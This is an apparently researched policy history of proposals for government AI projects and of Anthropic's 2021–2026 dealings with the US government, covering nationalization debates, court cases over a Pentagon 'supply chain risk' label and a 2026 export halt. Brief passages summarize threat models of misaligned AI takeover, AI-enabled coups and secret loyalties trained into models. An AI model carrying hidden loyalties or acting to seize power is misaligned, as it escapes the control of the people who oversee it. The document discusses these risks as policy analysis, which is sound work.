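Aschenbrenner expected this sort of arrangement. In *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the leading AI companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028. The companies might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He noted that this would give private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors make parts for nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one. After the most dangerous period, companies could sell civilian versions, as Boeing did with airliners.

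He wrote that he was a "big believer in the American private sector" and would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry. He had thought the same about AI until he joined an AI company and saw how it worked. His opinion of the technology and the firms building it apparently changed much more than his politics.

Aschenbrenner based part of his case for a government project on the risk of espionage. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file that can be copied. If China stole them, it would have the finished system without the cost of building it. Aschenbrenner thought no private company could keep out a determined Chinese intelligence service. Protecting the weights would take strict vetting, constant monitoring, secure rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres. He considered the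 need for this security a sufficient reason for a government project by itself.

It is a strong reason for the government to help with security, but a weaker one for merging the companies. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that the United States already keeps bomber and submarine designs secret while much of their supply chain remains private and open. A government project would also share the industry's weaknesses. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built from existing components could put Chinese "trojan horses" inside its own data centres. Moving production to the United States would take years.

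Competition with China was important to Aschenbrenner because he expected a fast takeoff. He thought superintelligence would make the American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so a lead of a few months could decide a war. To win, he thought, the government would have to pool the West's chips and scientists. He wanted Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies to join the project, on the model of the secret agreement under which Churchill and Roosevelt shared nuclear research. Other countries would receive the peaceful benefits of AI if they gave up building their own superintelligence. Yudkowsky had once argued that legislatures would be too slow to be useful in a fast takeoff. Aschenbrenner made much the same complaint about regulation, which he thought might work if AI developed slowly, but he concluded that a fast takeoff called for something more like a wartime command.

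A bigger lead would also leave time for safety. If tests of a new model gave worrying but unclear results, a project well ahead of China could wait three months before the next training run. A company that waited would risk falling behind its competitors unless they all agreed to wait. Aschenbrenner admitted that he was "not confident" a government project would make such decisions well, but he thought leaving them to start-ups was close to praying.

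His last main argument was about the chain of command. He compared a chief executive in charge of superintelligence to one with a private nuclear arsenal, and thought such a person might be able to overthrow the government. The executive wouldn't need the employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. He also distrusted the unusual boards that some AI companies had created to restrain their leaders, which he wrote had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. He pointed out that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, but that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He conceded that a "true libertarian" might prefer to let Musk and Altman command their own nuclear weapons.

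In the 1990s, Philip Zimmermann and the Extropians cited the danger of concentrated power as an argument against the state. Aschenbrenner cited it to justify state control, because he thought the most dangerous concentration would be inside a company. He was right that a company offers fewer safeguards than a constitution does. But if AI lets an executive do without employees, it may also let a president do without generals, who can refuse orders. That would remove one of the safeguards Aschenbrenner relied on.

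### The commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, sent lawmakers its annual report on 19 November 2024 (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every kind of thinking. It also wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, according to a passage quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

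The commission was proposing a partnership more than public ownership. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to use contracts with companies, as the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had. He left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and that there were risks to confront along the way. This argument for an American project works only if somebody can control AGI.

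Some effective altruists were horrified. In the discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* on their forum, one person wrote of crying all day and added, "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Aschenbrenner. Ivanka Trump had publicly recommended his essay. But there is little evidence that he influenced the commission. Hibbard and Altman had both compared AI to the Manhattan Project years earlier, and the commission, which exists to study China, already had reason to think about a race with China.

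*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of his forecasts up to 21 May 2026, found that most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure were on course, but most of his political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars for a national project, and no president had used the Defense Production Act to start one. Some of his deadlines run to 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to call those predictions wrong.

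### Did safety advocates encourage a race?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, January 2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, more broadly accused people who warn of extinction of having already caused one AI race and being about to cause another. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at a Singularity Institute event, and Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of AI helped to inspire OpenAI. Landau-Taylor recalled asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them MIRI's head, whether their publicity might speed up the research they feared. By his account, both thought this quite possible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm.

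He expected officials to react as entrepreneurs had. If activists convinced Washington that AI was the key to humanity's future, he wrote, it would develop AI for the military, as it had done with every powerful technology for a century. The same researchers would then move to military laboratories and go on talking about safety. He also rejected delay as a way to gain time, because he thought American institutions were getting worse and would handle AI less well in ten years. He recommended repairing them instead.

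Landau-Taylor's best evidence is his history of the companies. Governments may not always behave this way. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 although its officials knew how powerful such weapons could be. American officials would also surely have noticed ChatGPT and China's AI companies without safety advocates, so the advocates can't have been the only cause of a race. But Landau-Taylor identified a real gap in many proposals for regulation. An official who believes AI is too dangerous for companies may conclude that the government should build it, and SB 1047, for instance, would not have prevented the government from doing so.

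*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a narrower version of the charge, calling his story of national rivalry "performative", meaning that telling it makes the race more likely. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that countries failed to remove earlier threats to humanity because they treated them as matters of national defence. On this view, advocates could still raise the alarm as long as they described a danger to everyone. Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also wrote that if a government project was inevitable, an earlier start seemed better.

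### Why rivals might sabotage the project

The most prominent reply to the commission was *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who also regarded AI as a national security problem. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had sponsored SB 1047. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, a data company that did business with the Pentagon. The three rejected both a complete lack of regulation and a voluntary moratorium, but they gave particular attention to what they called the monopoly strategy.

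The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the project proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission as a compound in the American desert, full of chips that the government had obtained through the Defense Production Act. Satellites would easily find the compound, and the project would be hard to keep secret because many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have two reasons to attack it. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China might be destroyed along with everyone else, and if they kept control, China would be at their mercy.

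The danger would be greatest when AI began to do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues asked readers to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and no rival could safely wait to see the outcome.

A rival could begin with spying, then use well-placed or blackmailed insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly spoil the results. If this failed, it could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Putting the machines underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expected a standoff, which they called Mutual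 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side would refrain from seeking dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt.

In 2023 Yudkowsky alarmed many readers by writing that states should be willing to bomb data centres to enforce a treaty. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues said the threat of sabotage already existed and did not depend on a treaty. They wanted governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, letting rivals see into data centres and building them far from cities.

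The argument counts against any open attempt to get far ahead, whoever owns the project. If China would sabotage a government laboratory for being close to superintelligence, it has the same reason to sabotage OpenAI. But a government project makes the intention more obvious, and officials in a race may accept more danger than a company's customers would. Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who told Robert Oppenheimer that he would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere before an atomic test. A 10% risk of losing control of AI would be about 33,000 times as high.

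The standoff could fail if one side made a breakthrough that its rivals did not detect, or if a country mistook an accident for an attack. It also requires a lot of government involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues opposed a single national project, but they were not at all libertarian about AI. They wanted states to track advanced chips, help companies protect model weights and prepare cyberattacks on foreign data centres.

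### One project or several

In December 2024, Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which compares the two possibilities. The paper accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. But it argues that regulation could reduce racing too, and that some competition is useful because companies examine one another's products and try to look more responsible than their rivals.

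A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. In an invented example, the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 42 without a merger in either country. Pooling its chips might get the United States there in 30 months, but if this frightened China into a merger of its own and China then took 34 months, the American lead would shrink from six months to four. Hadshar and Davidson describe this mechanism. They also point out that politicians who created a project to beat China would find it hard to pause it at the crucial moment, which undermines Aschenbrenner's hope of using the lead for safety.

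It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. The government could also require strong security from several companies.

Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct or a reason to offer the public something better. It would also be much closer to the president than any of several companies could be. Its founders could limit its power by letting private firms adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. But a powerful project could later drop these policies, whereas a company in a competitive market has to serve its customers to survive. Hadshar and Davidson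 tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good, and said that readers should not be very confident of its benefits.

In April 2025 Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden published a longer report, "AI-Enabled Coups". It describes three ways AI could let someone seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, which has been necessary until now. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and the systems might pass it on to their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or build weapons. The researchers saw this danger from both heads of state and heads of companies. The report recommends rules against using AI for coups, checks for hidden loyalties, and shared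 access to powerful systems among several groups.

This is the concentration argument again, but people who favour regulation are now making it, and they apply it to companies as well as governments. Hadshar and Davidson suggested, for example, that several projects might each need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models. A cypherpunk would have seen that body as part of the problem, but Hadshar and Davidson saw it as a way to avoid something worse, provided it did not build AI itself.

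Their conclusion depends on how likely they think misaligned AI is to take over by itself, a risk they put below 10%. Suppose it is 8%, and a single project would remove a quarter of it. That would lower the risk by two percentage points, and a rise of more than two points in the risk of an equally bad dictatorship would outweigh the benefit. For someone who puts the risk of takeover at 80%, the same project would lower it by 20 points. People who share a fear of tyranny can therefore disagree about nationalization if their estimates of the risk from misaligned AI differ.

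They may not be able to choose between the two forever. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first company, country or group of countries to build AGI could gradually become a world government in practice. Hadshar and Davidson thought rules could prevent this, for instance by requiring the leader to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

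### Ngo on anarchy and concentrated power

Richard Ngo, who had argued with Daniel Kokotajlo about regulatory capture, tried to explain these disagreements in a talk to effective altruists in Boston shortly before the 2024 presidential election. He said that some people see AI risk mainly as a risk of anarchy. They worry that technology will let small groups do enormous harm, for instance with biological weapons, so they want central control. Others mainly fear concentrated power. They worry about the growth of bureaucracy and expect AI to make central control much easier and much worse, so they want decentralisation. Ngo thought both groups had a point, though he leaned towards the second and suspected that most of his audience leaned towards the first.

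He told the community that it had become influential enough to do great damage. He claimed that environmentalists had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power, and he could imagine AI safety advocates making similar mistakes, such as centralising power over AI, which might make it easier for an AI to take over. He asked for more political thinking grounded in history, and for rules with checks and balances as strong as a constitution's. He thought an agency with a veto over new models would not be enough. He said he did not know what the alternative would look like, but suggested studying how governments could use AI, for example to get a neutral opinion in a political dispute.

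The distinction is useful, but Ngo also linked central control with Democrats and decentralization with Republicans, which no longer fits the parties. A reader objected at the time that the left was already campaigning against the power of big technology companies and could easily come to fear concentrated AI. Within two years, a Republican president was talking about government ownership of part of the industry, and left-wing writers were demanding nationalization because they did not trust billionaires with so much power.

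### The arguments of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, payable in shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that a public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea a "partnership in this revolution". The Cato Institute estimated that his administration already held stakes in about 20 companies.

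The size of the stake would determine how much control the government had. OpenAI had raised $110 billion early in the year at a valuation of $840 billion, including the new money. At that price, the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered would be worth $42 billion, but it would give the government too few votes to control the company's decisions. The half that Sanders proposed would be worth $420 billion, and directors appointed by the fund could probably block most major decisions. His proposal was close to nationalization, while OpenAI's offer was mainly a way to share profits. There might be no profits to share for some time, since OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.

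David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, attacked the Sanders plan hours before Trump spoke. He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could give the United States a system of social control like China's. Adam Thierer, who had recommended Virginia Postrel's book to Helen Toner, objected in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that people call for central management or public ownership in every technological revolution, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. Mike Masnick, a writer on technology policy, complained in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Techdirt, 2026) that people who had called Democrats socialists were now giving the government shares in private firms. Old libertarian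 arguments were still in use, but libertarians could no longer rely on the president's party to support them.

Supporters of public ownership had different aims. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who took part in the encryption debates of the 1990s, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wanted the United States to consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved financially unviable, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). They thought the laboratories would still be valuable to the public. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave to oligarchs. This argument is close to Aschenbrenner's about the chain of command, though Ackerman made it from the left.

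Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not reject the idea either. In an online question session around early March, he wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely. Kahn (2026), in *The Pentagon’s fight with Anthropic was the first real test*, also quotes him as saying that people should be "terrified" of a private company making the most important ethical decisions, such as what to do about an incoming nuclear missile. Altman had privately suggested a public stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill. He may well have been sincere, since Brockman had in 2017 listed a government project among OpenAI's possible futures. But a public stake could also benefit OpenAI, because a government is less likely to let a company fail if it owns part of it.

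Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months warning technology leaders that "we're going to be nationalized". He blamed them for boasting that AI had let them dismiss most of their workers, because he thought such boasts would drive voters towards Sanders. His advice was about public relations, and he was protecting an industry that includes his own company, which earns much of its money from government contracts.

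The summer's debate about shares was mostly about jobs, wealth and who should profit, and safety was a minor theme. In January, Forethought had published work on another option, in which several governments would build AGI together. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether this is desirable and what the best feasible version might look like. A joint project would address some of the fears about a single country's dominance, but Forethought released most of the papers as unfinished work that it did not plan to continue.

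## Anthropic and the US government, 2021–2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply its AI on the military's terms. Few AI companies had asked for as much government supervision or tried as hard to win the government's business. Dario Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, many of them safety researchers. Its first large investors included the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both of whom also fund AI safety groups.

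### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, under which it tests new models for dangerous abilities and takes stricter precautions once a model reaches a set threshold. In late 2024, soon after the veto of SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* offered such policies as a "prototype" for law and urged governments to act within eighteen months.

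Anthropic wanted companies to publish a safety policy and the results of their risk tests, with some way to check that both were accurate. Since a company could satisfy that rule by promising very little, the law would also have to reward good policies. Anthropic had not decided how the law should do this. Regulators might name the dangers a policy must cover and leave the details to companies, or set standards for the policies. Anthropic also wanted the rules to be simple and narrow, because it feared that burdensome or illogical ones would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes.

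Anthropic preferred a federal law, which could override state laws, and saw state laws as a "backstop" in case Congress was slow. The eighteen months in which it had urged governments to act ended in spring 2026. By then California's SB 53 was in force, but Congress had passed nothing comparable.

Anthropic (2025) sent its proposals for the AI Action Plan to the White House on 6 March 2025, a week before OpenAI sent its own. Anthropic's first proposal was that the government should learn to test powerful models, while OpenAI's was preemption. Anthropic expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027. It wrote that if evidence showed such systems posed critical risks to national security, the law should require "developers like Anthropic" to test for those risks.

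Most of the other proposals would have cost Anthropic little or brought it business. It asked for tighter controls on chip exports, including on Nvidia's H20, which companies could still sell to China. Buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It also asked for export restrictions on the weights of certain models. In the United States, it wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and AI assistance wherever federal employees handled text, images, audio or video. It also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster.

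Export controls on chips mainly hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers, so Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence of whether it acted on principle. Compulsory testing would have been a significant burden on Anthropic, but also on its rivals. When the Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic welcomed its support for safety testing and for the use of AI in government, but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

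### The moratorium and the charge of regulatory capture

In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times in June, arguing that a patchwork of state rules was better than no rules. This was consistent with Anthropic's support for preemption, because the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

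Writers at *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, distrusted Amodei's motives. *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that his policy would reduce competition for Anthropic and harm innovation, security and consumers. Nicastro, in *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, argued that Amodei wanted the kind of regulation his company could afford.

David Sacks, then still advising Trump, made the same accusation on X in October 2025, writing that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them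 were its customers.

This is a good answer about start-ups but a less complete one about large rivals, since a company that already has a safety policy gains something when the law makes its competitors write one. Sacks's charge, however, does not fit Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047. Most of the company's requests were for a weaker bill, which it would have had little reason to seek if it wanted to burden competitors with paperwork.

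### Government testers and military customers

Anthropic also worked with the government as a partner. In 2024 it agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release, and the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with some parts of biological weapons development, and that voluntary exercises with both institutes had confirmed this. Few companies volunteer such facts about products they sell. But the institutes could only advise, and Anthropic could have ended the arrangement.

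Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Anthropic's military work in detail. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

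Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for these customers. They could use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making each decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

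### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Amodei gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. He and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contracts from December to March.

Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This is an unusual form of the knowledge argument, because he claimed to know more than officials about his own product but expressly deferred to them on running military operations. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect people. In a January 2026 essay he also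 warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Philip Zimmermann had made much the same concentration argument about surveillance to the Senate thirty years earlier.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that no supplier could have a veto over the military. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If that is accurate, a commander facing an attack had good reason to prefer another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one.

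### Threats and a blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, his department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the label is for products too dangerous to use and the act is for products the country needs.

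Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that depended on the technology, such as the Pentagon, had six months to stop. Hegseth then announced the label and forbade military contractors, suppliers and partners to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred them from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

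Hegseth also attacked the company's roots in the AI safety community, accusing it of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism." He wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. The 2023 pause letter had complained in nearly the same words about "unelected tech leaders" to argue for more control over AI companies, which Anthropic had also asked for.

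Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, according to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for defence against hackers. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) said the administration was in an awkward position, defending the label while trying to adopt Mythos.

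### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The orders of 27 February, and a label under a 2010 law on sensitive defence systems | A label under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases |
| Emergency ruling | In late March, Lin suspended the measures. | On 8 April, three appeals judges refused to suspend the label. |
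| Main ruling | On 27 August, Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic. | On 25 September, the judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. |
| Effect | The government cannot enforce the ban across agencies or the boycott by contractors. | The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had justified the label with a four-page memo by Michael. He had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-battle, but by the summer the government's lawyers argued only that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, but Lin did not accept public criticism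 as a reason for distrust. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, gave the same fear more weight. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

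The fear has some basis, because nobody can yet inspect a model and rule out a hidden loyalty. Forethought's researchers wanted checks for such loyalties in 2025 for this reason. But the same is true of every supplier's models, and Anthropic had stated its two limits openly and offered to leave, which one would not expect of a saboteur.

The judges also disagreed about how far a court should defer to the military. In April the Washington panel weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the panel acknowledged that Anthropic's refusal was the "impetus" for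 the label.

There were two labels, so a victory over one did not remove the other. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael insisting that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

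### Libertarians and safety advocates respond

Many libertarians who disliked Anthropic's ideas on regulation defended its right to refuse the government's demands. The Cato Institute filed a brief supporting it, together with Barlow's Electronic Frontier Foundation and a free speech group. Dean Ball joined another brief, although he had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan. Both positions followed from the same objection to officials controlling private companies.

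The Pentagon's defenders came from the nationalist right. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had overlooked the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer accepted, however, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain commercially from a rival's exclusion. Not all staff at these companies belong to the AI safety community, so the brief is only a partial guide to opinion there. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's limits, but it announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". The safety community's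 arguments could support either side of the dispute. People who feared an AI-assisted coup had reason to welcome a company that would refuse the president. Those who agreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner that no chief executive should command superintelligence had reason to agree with Hegseth's principle, though not necessarily with the punishment.

Anthropic's support for regulation was consistent with its refusal of the Pentagon's demand. It wanted rules that would forbid every large developer from taking certain risks, whereas Hegseth was telling one company what it must do for a customer. Hayek drew a similar distinction between laws that leave people free to pursue their own plans and commands that direct them to serve someone else's. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told the court that the government's measures after the refusal could reduce its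 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its valuation rose anyway, though Amodei could not have counted on that in February.

The distinction is harder to maintain if only a few companies can build the most capable AI. When one supplier of many refuses a contract, the government buys elsewhere, but if every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, their chief executives would in effect have set military policy, even if their reasons were good. Congress could avoid this by writing the limits into law, so that companies would not have to impose them by contract.

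### The halt of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. In a statement quoted by LBC (2026), Anthropic spoke of a "misunderstanding" and warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

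The government had imposed the controls over a cybersecurity risk that researchers at Amazon had identified in the models. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after the company had added safeguards against the risk. Anthropic also committed to working with officials on standards for assessing the security of AI models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

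The halt was probably more than a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that the government had mostly failed when it tried to restrict exports of encryption in the 1990s. But the encryption program PGP spread because anyone could copy it, while Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so a single letter from Washington was enough to shut it off worldwide. The comparison would be much closer for a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Gary Marcus objected that the order would encourage Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to take their skills back to China.

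The same critic wrote of Anthropic, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves", apparently meaning that its warnings about its own models had given officials grounds to act. The criticism has some basis. Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on some model weights in 2025. In June 2026, the month of the halt, it published a framework that would give governments legal authority to block dangerous AI models and to impose fines tied to a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. But Anthropic wanted that power to come from legislation, whereas the June order was a directive that officials sent to one company.

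### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in Washington, Trump received AI executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The signatories promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These commitments are voluntary, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

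The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to some. Reuters reported them that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Emil Michael, whose memo had described Anthropic as hostile, is a vice chair of the task force.

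The Accord could produce audits before 2028, when Illinois will begin requiring them. But a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty, and each company hires its own auditor. In 2024, Anthropic argued that voluntary policies needed enforceable rules behind them, because the public would want reassurance that companies were keeping their word. The Accord does not meet that standard, though it may be useful practice for a law that does.

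### The draft federal bill

Anthropic was working on such a law. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates complained the draft was weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The evaluators who checked models would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

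In 2024, Anthropic had already accepted overriding state laws as part of a federal standard. The main issue is how strong the federal standard would be. If evaluators need no license, a company could look for a lenient evaluator. A weak federal law that cancelled stricter state laws would resemble the moratorium that Amodei had opposed.

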